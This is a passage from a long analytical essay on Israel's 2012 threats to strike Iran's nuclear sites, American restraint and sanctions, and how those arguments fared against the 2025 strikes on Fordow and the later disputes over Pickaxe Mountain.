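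People had made similar predictions before. Foreign Policy recalled that Zenko had warned of a possible Israeli attack after September 2009, and that the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg had imagined one in the spring of 2011. Barak's warnings carried more weight because he was the defense minister and American intelligence could see his forces preparing.

At the same time, Barak and Netanyahu told almost nobody what they intended. They made cabinet ministers sign an extra secrecy agreement that forbade even off-the-record briefings about Iran. This prevented leaks and meant that American officials could not find a minister or general who knew for certain that Israel was bluffing.

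### How Washington held Israel back

Gary Samore, who coordinated Obama's policy on weapons of mass destruction, told Sobelman that stopping an Israeli attack became "the more immediate objective than stopping Iran". American agencies reportedly spied on the Israeli prime minister's office, hacked into video from Israeli drones and fighters, and tracked moonless nights, when a raid would be easier to hide.

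The easiest way to hold Israel back was to keep sending senior visitors. American officials thought that Israel could not attack while the vice president, the national security adviser or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs was on his way there. Shapiro said that each visit delayed a possible attack by about three weeks, counting the time before and after the trip. If Israel really would lose its option to strike in the autumn of 2012, about a dozen visits would have covered the time that remained.

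The administration also argued in public that an attack would be a mistake. Dempsey called it "not prudent" in February, and in August he said he did not want to be "complicit" if Israel went ahead. Days later Yediot Aharonot reported that Washington had told Iran it would not support an Israeli attack, as long as Iran left American interests in the Persian Gulf alone. If the report was true, the message made an Israeli strike less risky for the United States but riskier for Israel, which might have had to fight without American help.

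American officials also used Israeli opposition to a strike. In July 2012 Yediot Aharonot, citing American sources, reported in a banner headline that the heads of Israel's armed forces and security services all opposed an attack. Israeli voters could now read that the people who would have to carry out the operation did not want it, and the story revealed no American secrets.

*Why Netanyahu Backed Down*, an October 2012 New York Times article by Graham Allison and Shai Feldman, gives more credit to friendlier methods. The administration increased military aid, shared more intelligence and built closer ties between the two defense establishments, so Israeli security officials had more to lose from a quarrel with Washington. Allison and Feldman cite a poll in which 77% of Israelis opposed an attack without American approval and 71% supported one with it. By their account, Netanyahu could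 not win a majority even in his nine-member inner cabinet.

Sobelman, too, finds that the United States never threatened to abandon Israel or reconsider the alliance. The effect of the American campaign to restrain Israel is hard to judge, because Dagan and Ashkenazi had opposed an attack before the campaign began. Washington probably strengthened existing opposition.

### What changed in American policy

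Sanctions are the clearest case of Israeli influence. Treasury officials had been increasing pressure on Iran gradually. They held back action against its central bank and oil sector as their "final bullet" because they feared that losing Iranian oil would drive up prices. In December 2011, after heavy Israeli lobbying, the Senate voted unanimously to sanction the central bank and the oil sector over the administration's objections. The European Union soon added an oil embargo, and in March 2012 the international payments network SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Iran's crude oil exports fell by 60% from their pre-2011 level.

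In December, Senator Robert Menendez, who helped lead the American sanctions effort, argued that "published reports say we have about a year" and that sanctions had to start well before then. He meant the time left before Iran got a nuclear weapon, whereas Barak's deadline was the date after which Israeli bombs would stop being useful. The confusion probably helped Israel, since a date for an Iranian bomb is more alarming.

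William Burns, then deputy secretary of state, thought Obama would have imposed the sanctions eventually but might have taken "another year or so" without Israel's campaign. Shapiro agreed that Israel had pushed the administration to go "farther, faster". Both were recalling events several years later, but neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate Israel's success, since crediting Israel meant admitting that their own government had given way to pressure.

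Burns said American diplomats then raised the Israeli threat with Russia, China, India and the Europeans to persuade them to accept sanctions or buy less Iranian oil. Shapiro had no doubt that Chinese officials listened closely when Americans described a possible Israeli strike. The Americans could present sanctions as the alternative to a war that would threaten everyone's oil supply.

There were other reasons for the sanctions. Joshi, in his RUSI analysis, called Iran's failure to cooperate fully with the IAEA the "principal enabler" of the tougher measures, and the agency had described Iran's alleged weapons work in detail in November 2011. Joshi's account is compatible with Burns's view, because Iran's conduct made harsh sanctions justifiable and the fear of an Israeli attack made governments hurry to impose them.

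The sanctions also weakened the case for an attack. In the earlier example, waiting becomes Israel's better choice once the chance that it solves the problem rises from 30% to about 38%. If the threat of a strike led to sanctions that raised the chance that much, Israel had good reason to threaten a strike but not to carry one out.

Israel had less success in securing an American promise to use force. Obama told Goldberg in March 2012 that "as president of the United States, I don't bluff", and two days later he told AIPAC, the main pro-Israel lobby in Washington, that his options included military action. He also said clearly for the first time that he aimed to prevent a nuclear-armed Iran, not contain one. Panetta called the statements "carefully crafted" gestures meant to reassure the Israelis. They did not reassure Barak, who privately wondered whether Obama's claim not to bluff was itself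 a bluff. When Netanyahu demanded in September that Obama announce a red line, the administration refused because it wanted to leave the president "decision-making room".

The Pentagon also sped up its work on the MOP, partly to convince Israel that it could wait. Panetta recalled showing Barak what the weapon could do. Barak wrote that in the first two years of Israel's preparations the United States had been "no more ready" than Israel, but that by 2012 American munitions and planning had improved enormously. Israel's campaign can explain only part of this, since the United States already had the MOP, but every improvement gave Israel less reason to strike first.

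The war scare also pushed Washington toward negotiation. Burns, who later helped lead the secret talks with Iran, said that Israel's apparent preparations "accelerated" the administration's interest in diplomacy because war seemed closer. Dagan said much the same, and blamed Netanyahu for pushing Washington toward talks. But the diplomatic effort had begun earlier. Obama had written to Khamenei in 2009, and John Kerry, then a senator, was passing messages through Oman in 2011. The United States and Iran opened a direct channel there in July 2012 and made it permanent in March 2013.

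Those talks led to the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear program, which Netanyahu called a "historic mistake". His campaign had helped bring about both the sanctions he wanted and a settlement he thought was bad. Governments that accepted costly sanctions to avoid a war were likely to accept a compromise for the same reason, so he could not easily have gotten the sanctions without risking such a settlement.

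### Bluff or real plan

Barak has maintained that he wanted to attack. In recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015, he described three occasions when Israel considered it. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015) summarizes his account. The first time, the military was not ready. In 2011 the new chief of staff, Benny Gantz, said it was ready, but two ministers, Ya'alon and Yuval Steinitz, objected that Israel might suffer too many losses. JTA quotes Barak as saying of the 2012 plan, "We intended to carry it out". The plan clashed with the joint exercise, so he asked Panetta to move the exercise.

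The exercise fits poorly with Barak's account. Truthout's *How Close Was Israel to Bombing Iran?* points out that the postponement became public in mid-January, which left Israel plenty of time to attack that spring. Israel did not attack, and Barak said only that he and Netanyahu could not find the right moment. Yossi Alpher, a former aide to Barak, said in 2012 that most retired security officials opposed an attack but kept quiet to avoid spoiling Netanyahu's "successful bluster".

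In *The attack on Iran that wasn't*, a review of Barak's 2018 memoir, the former Israeli military analyst Meir concludes that the plan was real. Barak pressed ministers to approve an immediate attack and discussed concrete plans with American leaders. He expected limited retaliation and thought that damaging a few critical sites would show Iran that rebuilding was pointless because Israel "could always attack again". In Meir's reading, the summer of 2012 was the last possible time for the attack, and American opposition ended the plan that October.

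Barak's memoir is weak evidence that he was not bluffing, because admitting to a bluff would make Israel's future threats less believable and his own role look less serious. Meir says the memoir describes Gantz as a supporter of the military option, but The Conversation's *How Israel’s military stopped Netanyahu attacking Iran* includes Gantz among the commanders who unanimously opposed an attack in the summer of 2012. Gantz may have told ministers that the army could attack while advising them not to order it.

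Pardo did not know what Netanyahu intended, although he ran one of the organizations that would have carried out the attack. In 2016 he told Sobelman that he had always had doubts and that a deception of this kind would have required hiding it from everyone else, including him. Two years later he said on television that when a prime minister orders a countdown, "he isn't playing games with you". He took the order seriously enough to ask legal advisers who had the authority to start a war. But he also said Netanyahu might have given it so the Americans would find out and do something.

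Yaakov Amidror, Netanyahu's national security adviser, said he personally believed the two leaders "were not bluffing". Sobelman notes that people talk this way about someone else's intentions, which suggests that even Amidror had not been told. Samore recalled that Vice President Joe Biden thought the threat was "a big bluff", while Obama and Panetta felt they had to take it seriously.

The main difficulty is that a good bluff would have left nearly the same evidence as a real plan. For any piece of evidence $E$,

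$$\frac{P(\text{plan}\mid E)}{P(\text{bluff}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{plan})}{P(\text{bluff})} \times \frac{P(E\mid\text{plan})}{P(E\mid\text{bluff})}.$$

Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely. A leader who meant to attack would certainly have given the 15-day order, and one who was bluffing might have given it 80% of the time. The order then raises the probability of a real plan only from 50% to 56%. The lack of an attack is also weak evidence, because ministers, generals or Washington could have blocked a real plan. If the chance of that was 70%, the lack of an attack lowers the probability to 47%.

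Secret efforts to win over ministers are more informative, since a leader who only wanted to frighten Washington had less need to make them. In October 2012, well before Barak's recordings and memoir appeared, Allison and Feldman reported that such efforts had gone on for months. But this evidence is not conclusive, because Barak and Netanyahu knew that some of their security chiefs talked to the Americans every day and may have expected word of the cabinet discussions to reach Washington.

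Barak and Netanyahu may also not have decided whether to strike. Barak told Sobelman that people believed the threat because "it was all real, which doesn't necessarily mean that we would have done it". A government can prepare seriously, see what the preparations achieve and put off the final choice. If so, even a complete record of their thinking in early 2012 might not show what they would have done if the sanctions had failed and the cabinet had agreed.

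### How the deadline moved

The campaign lost much of its force in September 2012, when Barak met Rahm Emanuel, a confidant of Obama, and told him that he no longer favored a strike. Barak did this without informing Netanyahu. Sobelman writes that the disclosure practically destroyed the credibility of Israel's threat in Washington. The secrecy had worked because only two people could say whether the threat was real, and one of them had now effectively withdrawn it.

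On 27 September Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that the relevant question was at what stage "can we no longer stop Iran from getting the bomb", according to the official *Text* of his speech (2012). That was close to Barak's question, but Netanyahu's answer depended on how far Iran had got in enriching uranium. He held up a drawing of a bomb divided into three stages of enrichment and drew a red line before the end of the second, in which Iran was enriching to 20%. UN News' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for ‘red line’ for action* quotes him as saying that Iran would finish that stage "by next spring, at most by next summer". St. Louis Jewish Light's *Netanyahu* (2012) reported that this put the deadline months after the American election.

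The following week Netanyahu accused Barak of conspiring with the Obama administration behind his back. At the end of October Barak gave the Daily Telegraph his own explanation for the delay. *Israel Says Iran Has Pulled Back From the Brink of Nuclear Weapon* (Blair, 2012) quotes him as saying that the crisis would "probably" have peaked before the American election if Iran had not converted more than a third of its 20% enriched uranium for civilian use. He said this had put off the "moment of truth" by eight to 10 months.

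| Date of statement | Source | Deadline | What would happen then |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | Barak on CNN | About August 2012 | Nobody could do anything practical to stop Iran |
| January 2012 | Israeli estimate in Bergman's article | About the end of October 2012 | Iran could withstand an Israeli attack |
| February 2012 | Barak on Israeli television | The end of 2012 | A meaningful delay would become difficult by any means |
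| September 2012 | Netanyahu at the UN | Spring or summer 2013 | Iran would finish enriching to 20% |
| October 2012 | Barak in the Telegraph | Eight to 10 months later than expected | The "moment of truth" |

Barak's claim about the election and Netanyahu's new date both fit the uranium figures well. According to RUSI, Iran's total production of 20% uranium doubled between February and August, to 189.4 kilograms, which means it was making about 15 kilograms a month. Bergman had reported that a bomb required about 227 kilograms. If Iran had kept all its material, it would have reached that amount in two and a half months, around the time of the American election. With only the 91.4 kilograms it had left, it needed about nine months, until May or June 2013.

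But this was a different deadline from the one Barak had announced in 2011. Converting uranium delayed the point at which Iran would have enough for a bomb, but it did not make Fordow easier to attack. A commentator in The Jewish Press made this objection at the time. Barak had said in August that Israel's decision depended on Iran's approach to immunity, and Iran was still fortifying and dispersing its facilities. The commentator said that if this argument had been sound in August, it was still sound in October.

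Later events strengthened the objection. Fordow received the last of its centrifuges in November 2012, within weeks of the date by which Israel had expected Iran to be able to withstand an Israeli attack. If filling the plant would make Iran immune, the original deadline was roughly accurate, and Israel let it pass. Barak and Netanyahu gave new dates based on uranium rather than announcing that Israel had lost its military option.

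Whether the threats moved the uranium deadline depends on why Iran converted the material. Barak offered three possible reasons. In The Forward's *Iran Steps Back From Bomb*, he suggests that public talk of an Israeli or American operation "deterred them from trying to come closer". Israel National News reports his other two, that Iran may have wanted to avoid raising tensions before the American election or to show the IAEA that it could cooperate. Iran itself said it needed fuel for the Tehran research reactor. The timing fits all four reasons, so telling them apart would take evidence from inside the Iranian government.

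Iran's other decisions that summer suggest that threats had a limited effect. While it was reducing its usable stock of 20% uranium, it added more than a thousand centrifuges at Fordow. A government that feared an attack soon could sensibly have given up some of the material that might provoke a strike while completing the plant that might survive one. The pressure may have given Israel more time before Iran could build a bomb, but it did not slow the process that Barak had said would take away Israel's ability to stop Iran.

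## How the argument fared against events from 2013 to 2026

Fordow was full of centrifuges by November 2012, but nobody bombed it for more than twelve years. The attacks by Israel and then the United States in June 2025 tested most of Barak's claims. The test was imperfect because by then Iran had far more highly enriched uranium than in 2012 and the United States had a better bomb.

### Fordow under the 2015 agreement

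In 2012 Iran was approaching immunity mainly by filling the deep hall at Fordow with centrifuges. Its July 2015 agreement with six world powers largely emptied that hall. Iran promised not to enrich uranium or keep any nuclear material there for 15 years. It could leave 1,044 of its old centrifuges in place but had to move the others to storage at Natanz under IAEA monitoring. Nationwide, it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride.

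These terms come close to what Barak demanded on CNN in April 2012. Iran did not close Fordow, but it gave up nearly all of its enriched uranium and accepted much tighter inspections. By Barak's list, Iran had left the zone of immunity without being bombed by the time the agreement took effect in January 2016. But it could return, because Fordow was still as deeply buried, the spare centrifuges still existed, and the limits on the site were due to expire in 2031.

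President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. A year later, Iran began to abandon the agreement's limits one by one. It was enriching uranium at Fordow again by November 2019 and reached 20% there in January 2021. It first enriched to 60% at Natanz in April 2021 and did the same at Fordow in November 2022.

On the arithmetic used earlier, a kilogram of 90% uranium takes 1.5 kilograms of 60% feed and about 4.5 SWU, so nearly 98% of the work is already done. Just before the 2025 attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of this material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. (The usual figure of 441 kilograms is the weight of the uranium alone, unlike the 2012 figures for uranium hexafluoride.)

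| | August 2012 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Most enriched stock in usable form | 62 kg of uranium at 20% | 441 kg of uranium at 60% |
| What it would yield at 90% | 13 to 14 kg | about 290 kg |
| Bombs, at 25 kg each | none | 11 |
| Work left per kilogram at 90% | 18.5 SWU | 4.5 SWU |

With this feed, Fordow's 2,784 old centrifuges could in principle have made enough material for one bomb in about two weeks, compared with almost eight months starting from uranium enriched to 3.5%.

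### What Israel could reach

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States hit three of them on 22 June. These dates come from *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Persian text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

Israel had better conditions than anyone could have counted on in 2012. Within days it claimed control of the air over Tehran, and its aircraft kept returning for almost two weeks, but it did not destroy the halls at Fordow. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain*, writes that damaging them required American B-2 bombers and their special munitions. Israel bombed the access routes to the plant the day after the American raid, which is roughly what Eitan thought it could do.

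This is good evidence that Barak was right about Fordow itself. If Israel did have a secret way of destroying the plant, it took a large risk by leaving its most important target to an American president who might have refused.

But his claim was about the whole program, and events supported that claim much less well. Arab News' *Is Iran's Pickaxe Mountain beyond the reach of US bunker-busters?* lists centrifuge factories, laboratories and research centers among the targets. Faragasso, an analyst at the Institute for Science and International Security, told Australia's ABC in a report carried by NZCity that Israeli strikes had largely eliminated Iran's ability to make and assemble centrifuges, and that Iran could no longer produce uranium hexafluoride.

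An American official argued in 2012 that there were other ways to slow Iran, such as destroying the factories that supplied centrifuge parts. The 2025 campaign supports him. Israel could cause serious delay even though it couldn't reach the halls at Fordow, because a protected plant depends on many unprotected ones. Barak could answer that he had spoken of a "surgical" operation, which twelve days of bombing was not. That defends what he said, but it weakens the case for his deadline, because Israel could still delay Iran after a surgical operation was no longer possible.

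### Twelve bombs at two ventilation shafts

A single MOP probably could not have bored through to the halls at Fordow, so the American planners sent the bombs down two ventilation shafts. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained the plan to reporters on 26 June 2025. B-2 bombers dropped six MOPs at each shaft, which Iran had covered with concrete shortly before the raid. The first bomb was to break the concrete, the next four were to drop down the open shaft at more than 1,000 feet per second and explode inside the complex, and the sixth was a spare. Caine said the bombs had gone where the planners wanted them.

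CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), a study from a Washington research institute, differs slightly on the mechanics. It reports the same 12 bombs but six craters, which it attributes to "double tapping", in which a second bomb falls into the hole made by the first and carries the blast deeper. In both accounts, the blast travelled through the shafts into the halls, so the exact thickness of the rock mattered less than writers in 2012 supposed.

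Israel had estimated that Iran would be able to withstand an American attack by about April 2013. Unless the raid failed far more badly than anyone now claims, that estimate was wrong by a wide margin. Israel had allowed for Iranian digging but apparently not for improvements in America's ability to attack. The Pentagon had worked on the MOP and on this target for years. CSIS infers from the raid's accuracy that the attackers knew a great deal about the plant's interior and may have had its blueprints. Some of that knowledge may have come from the documents Israel seized in 2018. In the earlier notation, America's $d(A, M, t)$ rose over time instead of falling.

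This does not prove that the same raid would have worked in 2013, with an earlier version of the bomb and less intelligence. The United States also could not repeat the raid at will. The official who spoke to Haaretz in 2012 had counted on the United States being able to strike many times, but CSIS reports that MOPs are scarce and that the Pentagon is still replacing those it used.

### How long a delay the strikes caused

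Trump wrote on social media that "Obliteration is an accurate term!" The Los Angeles Times' *Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) quoted the remark a year later alongside his new threats. An early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked within days of the raid, estimated that it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months. CIA director John Ratcliffe replied that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In early July the Pentagon's spokesman estimated the delay at one to two years, probably closer to two. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that the centrifuges at Fordow were no longer working, but that Iran could have a few cascades running again within months.

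The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ratcliffe was talking about rebuilding plants, and Grossi about starting a few cascades. A few cascades would be enough to produce material for a bomb from 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Three hundred of Iran's oldest centrifuges could make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from that stock in about four and a half months, if Iran had kept the stock and could install the machines secretly.

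The bombed plants have stayed out of action longer than the leaked assessment implied. Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026), an Arabic report. That was 16 months after the raid, a little under half of the three years that Barak thought a strike might gain. But the United States and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites again in 2026, so the first raid alone does not explain the delay in the later months. Iran may also have seen no point in repairing buildings its enemies could bomb again.

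Eitan predicted in 2012 that Iran would reopen blocked entrances within three months. Ben-Yishai writes that Iran needed several months to clear the damaged tunnels at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, so Eitan was roughly right about the digging time. But he was wrong to treat it as the whole delay, because a cleared entrance is of little use if the centrifuges behind it are wrecked and the factories that made them are gone.

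### The uranium that inspectors cannot find

The strikes also ended most of the outside world's direct knowledge of the program. According to the IAEA report, as published by Tabnak, the agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June 2025. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The two sides agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections would resume. Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November, the same day the agency's Board of Governors passed a resolution in which it asked Iran for a full account of the uranium.

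As of November 2026, inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA could not establish how much enriched uranium Iran had, in what form, or where, so it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some. Tabnak points out that this finding reflects missing evidence, and it does not show that Iran has begun to make a weapon.

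Most clues to the location of Iran's highly enriched uranium point to Isfahan, where Iran has a network of tunnels. The Times of Israel reports that in June 2026 Grossi spoke of a "widespread impression" that the stock was still near there. Two months earlier, Michael Crowley reported in an article carried by Business Standard that Grossi placed about half of it at Isfahan without saying where the rest might be. Ben-Yishai writes that the American raid buried some of it at Fordow. These accounts are compatible if most of the uranium is under Isfahan and some under Fordow, but nobody has checked whether it is.

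Iran had several days' warning before the Americans joined in. Firstpost reported that Tehran claimed to have moved its key material before the American strikes, and that experts thought it could have removed some 400 kilograms. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* raises the possibility that Iran moved uranium or equipment into another mountain site before 22 June, and notes that a satellite picture of 18 June shows a truck leaving the tunnels. One truck is weak evidence of a transfer, though moving a stock of this size would not take many trucks.

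Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has ever seen. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due the next day, when the bombing began. Crowley dates the declaration to March. Diplomats suspect that the plant is inside the tunnels but have not confirmed it. In June 2025 the United States attacked only the entrances to those tunnels, with cruise missiles. If the plant is there and contains working centrifuges, Iran could have both uranium and centrifuges in tunnels that the attackers sealed but did not destroy.

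Dispersal and concealment, which reporters mostly ignored, are the parts of Barak's definition that have held up best. American bombs could penetrate Fordow, whose location was well known, but they were no use against uranium that nobody could find.

The attacks made this problem worse by driving out the inspectors. Joshi's condition is $T_b < T_d + T_r$. Bombing the plants destroyed centrifuges, which lengthened the breakout time, $T_b$. But it may also have lengthened the detection time, $T_d$, because detection now depends on satellites and spies, which may take far longer to notice a small plant than inspectors who follow the uranium. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported on 13 November that Iran had told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while Iran faced military threats. Iran's deputy foreign minister said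 that inspectors would have to wait until the war had ended for good.

Iran's remaining obstacles come after enrichment. Iran can enrich the stock it already has without making new uranium hexafluoride, so the loss Faragasso described limits future growth more than a first bomb. Turning weapons-grade gas into metal is harder to skip, and CSIS says the strikes destroyed the Isfahan facilities that would have done this.

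### Whether immunity led to a bomb

Barak had also claimed that Khamenei meant to become immune before ordering a bomb. In March 2025, more than twelve years after Fordow filled up, Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003.

This fits Clapper's view, that Khamenei was weighing costs and benefits, better than it fits Barak's. It doesn't refute Barak, who had also said that Khamenei feared an American attack. American bombers could still reach Fordow, so someone who believed Barak in 2012 could say that Khamenei was still waiting. But if Barak's theory is compatible with twelve years without a bomb, it gave no reason to expect one soon after the window closed, and the argument for striking in 2012 depended on that expectation.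 Khamenei himself can't settle the matter, because the opening strikes of the next war killed him on 28 February 2026, Asharq Al-Awsat reports.

### Pickaxe Mountain

The reasoning of 2012 was revived over Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, a mountain about two kilometers south of Natanz that Western officials and reporters call Pickaxe Mountain. On 2 July 2020 an explosion wrecked an above-ground centrifuge plant at Natanz, in sabotage widely attributed to Israel. The head of Iran's atomic energy organization then announced a replacement "in the heart of the mountain", according to Israel Hayom's *What is Iran's secretive Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026). As with Fordow, danger to Natanz led Iran to build underground. Dagan had preferred sabotage to bombing, but in this case sabotage gave Iran a reason to build a site that would be much harder to attack.

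Estimates of the depth vary as widely as those for Fordow once did.

| Where the figure appears | Depth of the halls at Pickaxe Mountain |
|---|---|
| Institute for Science and International Security, 2022, cited by Israel Hayom | 78 to 145 meters |
| Open-source estimates cited by CSIS | 80 to 100 meters |
| Wall Street Journal, July 2026, cited by Ben-Yishai | 100 to 135 meters |
| Crowley | about 2,000 feet (610 meters) deeper than Fordow |

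The last figure cannot be right. Crowley attributes it to the Institute, whose own upper estimate is 145 meters in total. Most likely, the depth of the halls was confused with the height of the mountain. The peak rises to about 1,600 meters above sea level, and the Institute's 2022 study put it about 650 meters, or 2,100 feet, above the peak at Fordow.

The other figures are uncertain too. Outsiders can measure the height of the ridge above the entrances and the piles of excavated rock, but CSIS points out that a tunnel sloping up produces the same pile as one sloping down. Even the lowest depth estimate exceeds the reported reach of the MOP, so an attacker would again need a weak point. A ventilation shaft may be one, and Noon Post reports that in 2024 the Institute identified a probable shaft near the eastern entrances. But Iran has seen what happened to the shafts at Fordow and has had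 time to change the design.

#### What is inside

*Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* (Norman, Peled and Ward, 2026) reported on 21 July 2026 that Israel had concluded Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain after the June 2025 war. Ben-Yishai dates the transfers from the fall of 2025 and says the machines had survived the bombing or suffered only light damage. On 16 July, a news digest had summarized the Institute's view, which had the opposite emphasis. Albright (2026), in *What to Know About Pickaxe Mountain*, judged from satellite pictures that the facility was still under construction and not yet operational. He thought it was large enough to hold an enrichment plant, and probably also workshops for making bomb components from uranium metal.

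Both reports can be true, because centrifuges can be stored in a tunnel that is not ready to run them. A working plant needs power, cooling, piping and cascades that technicians have assembled and tested. The satellite evidence fits a site still under construction. CSIS saw construction traffic but no other vehicles and no added security, and thought the site probably could not enrich uranium yet. It could neither confirm nor refute the Israeli claim.

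That claim deserves some caution because it rests on intelligence that Israel passed to Washington, and outsiders have not seen the evidence. Israel may have wanted to make an American attack on the site more likely. Trump himself said of the centrifuges, "They may have, we don't have it on record" (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026, *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*).

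If the claim is true, it matters even though no centrifuges are running, because Iran would already have the machines on site to install. Once running, two thousand old centrifuges could turn uranium enriched to 60% into 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in about three weeks.

#### A reason for a war that left it standing

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In March, Trump explained the decision by saying that Iran had begun work at a site protected by granite and "wanted to go a lot deeper", in remarks that WHMI carried. In an April address he said that Iran's leaders, after losing three sites, had "sought to rebuild their nuclear program at a totally different location". Analysts told Crowley that Trump clearly meant Pickaxe Mountain.

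This is Barak's argument in outline. Yet neither country bombed the tunnels in June 2025 or in the war that began in February, according to CP24's *What is Pickaxe Mountain, the Iranian nuclear-linked site threatened by Trump* (2026). The only reported attack was on a vehicle outside the site in early March.

A government that goes to war because a site will soon be too well protected to destroy would normally attack that site. The failure to attack Pickaxe Mountain in June 2025 is easy to explain, because it was empty or nearly so. Several reasons are possible for 2026. Ben-Yishai says an attack would need proof of nuclear activity, new stocks of bombs and planning accurate to within meters. Crowley adds that rubble could make it harder to remove any uranium stored inside. Perhaps the site was already immune, in the sense that no available bomb could do enough damage to be worth dropping.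 Or it may have been one of many arguments for a war that Trump had other reasons to fight. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, but either of the last two would make Pickaxe Mountain a poor example of striking before immunity.

Behnam Ben Taleblu of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that supported the war, has argued the chance to destroy the site may already have narrowed. According to Arab News, he suggested sealing the entrances instead, so that getting back in would be slow and expensive. Eitan dismissed this option in 2012, and Iran has been preparing for it. CSIS describes entrances built with a U-shaped bend, which stops a missile from flying straight down the tunnel and weakens the blast.

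Some supporters of the war wanted to send soldiers into Pickaxe Mountain. One expert told Crowley that disabling the halls would probably take military engineers with high explosives, and another proposed a chemical that would keep people out for a century. Helicopters and transport aircraft would have to fly deep into Iran under fire, and the troops would be exposed to drones and missiles while they worked. Even if bombers can't destroy the site, a government willing to lose soldiers there might still be able to disable it.

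#### Digging against bombs

Iran sped up work at the site as the danger of attack grew. By September 2025 it had built 4,000 feet of new security wall and covered one eastern entrance with dirt and rock, according to Kurdistan24's *After U.S. Strikes, Iran Increases Work at Mysterious Underground Site*. The Jerusalem Post reported that satellite pictures from February 2026 suggested Iran was using the delay before an expected attack to harden the tunnels further. Radar images analyzed by CSIS show more activity since January 2026 than at any time since the site's initial construction, and they show concrete on the roads and stronger entrances.

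CSIS found that construction continued at a high rate during the cease-fire, although Iran had promised in a memorandum of 17 June 2026 to keep its nuclear program as it was. Fighting resumed on 7 July. Iran could say that digging a tunnel does not change its enrichment, but an adversary worried about immunity would see the tunnel as the most important change. An agreement meant to keep the sites vulnerable to a strike would therefore have to mention construction explicitly.

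The United States has been working on ways to reach more deeply buried sites. The Pentagon awarded a contract for a prototype successor to the MOP in September 2025, according to JNS's *US evaluates advanced bunker-busting capabilities as secret Iranian nuclear fortress expands* (2026). Just before the war, it ordered urgent repairs to an underground test site in New Mexico, and sources told CNN that the tests were meant to find a way to hit Iran's deepest facilities. If a new bomb works, Pickaxe Mountain could leave the zone of immunity, as Fordow did, without any change inside Iran.

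A second new site raises a different problem because its purpose is unclear. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) describes tunnels near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain, where construction became visible in December 2025. An analyst told Cook that the site might be a missile base but it was too early to know. A government that struck every suspicious tunnel before learning its purpose would be at war more or less permanently, but if it waited to find out, it might learn too late.

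No strike on Pickaxe Mountain had been reported by late November 2026. Trump had said in July that the United States would "take out" the site "probably relatively soon" (Ynet, *'Deeper, larger and more fortified'*, 2026), and he repeated the threat in September and October. On 26 November he told reporters that "we would absolutely hit Pickaxe Mountain" if American strikes resumed, "but we haven't seen any real activity there" (Rai, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*, 2026). Qatar and Pakistan were still carrying proposals between the United States and Iran. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said earlier that month that the two sides were not close to a breakthrough (Khaama Press, *Trump Warns Iran Over Possible US Strike on Pickaxe Mountain*).

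Trump's threshold had moved back toward Obama's. In July he said that centrifuges meant nothing without uranium and that "we follow the material". That threshold is sensible if American intelligence can track the uranium, which the IAEA cannot do.

### Whether waiting paid

One argument that waiting was right is that Iran still had no bomb in 2025, thirteen years after the supposed last chance to stop it. For part of that time an agreement kept Fordow free of uranium, which an Israeli raid could not have done. When Israel did attack, the Americans joined in with a weapon and a plan that had improved since 2012. Retaliation was also weaker than Dagan had feared. Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah in 2024, the Syrian government allied with Iran had fallen, and no second front opened in Lebanon or Syria in June 2025. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel during the twelve-day war.

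But Iran also used the time. Its stockpile grew from less than one bomb's worth of 20% enriched uranium to enough 60% enriched uranium for eleven bombs, if enriched further. It declared a third enrichment plant that nobody has inspected and dug a complex that may be deeper than Fordow. If Israel had struck in 2012 and struck again whenever Iran rebuilt, Iran might never have accumulated so much enriched uranium.

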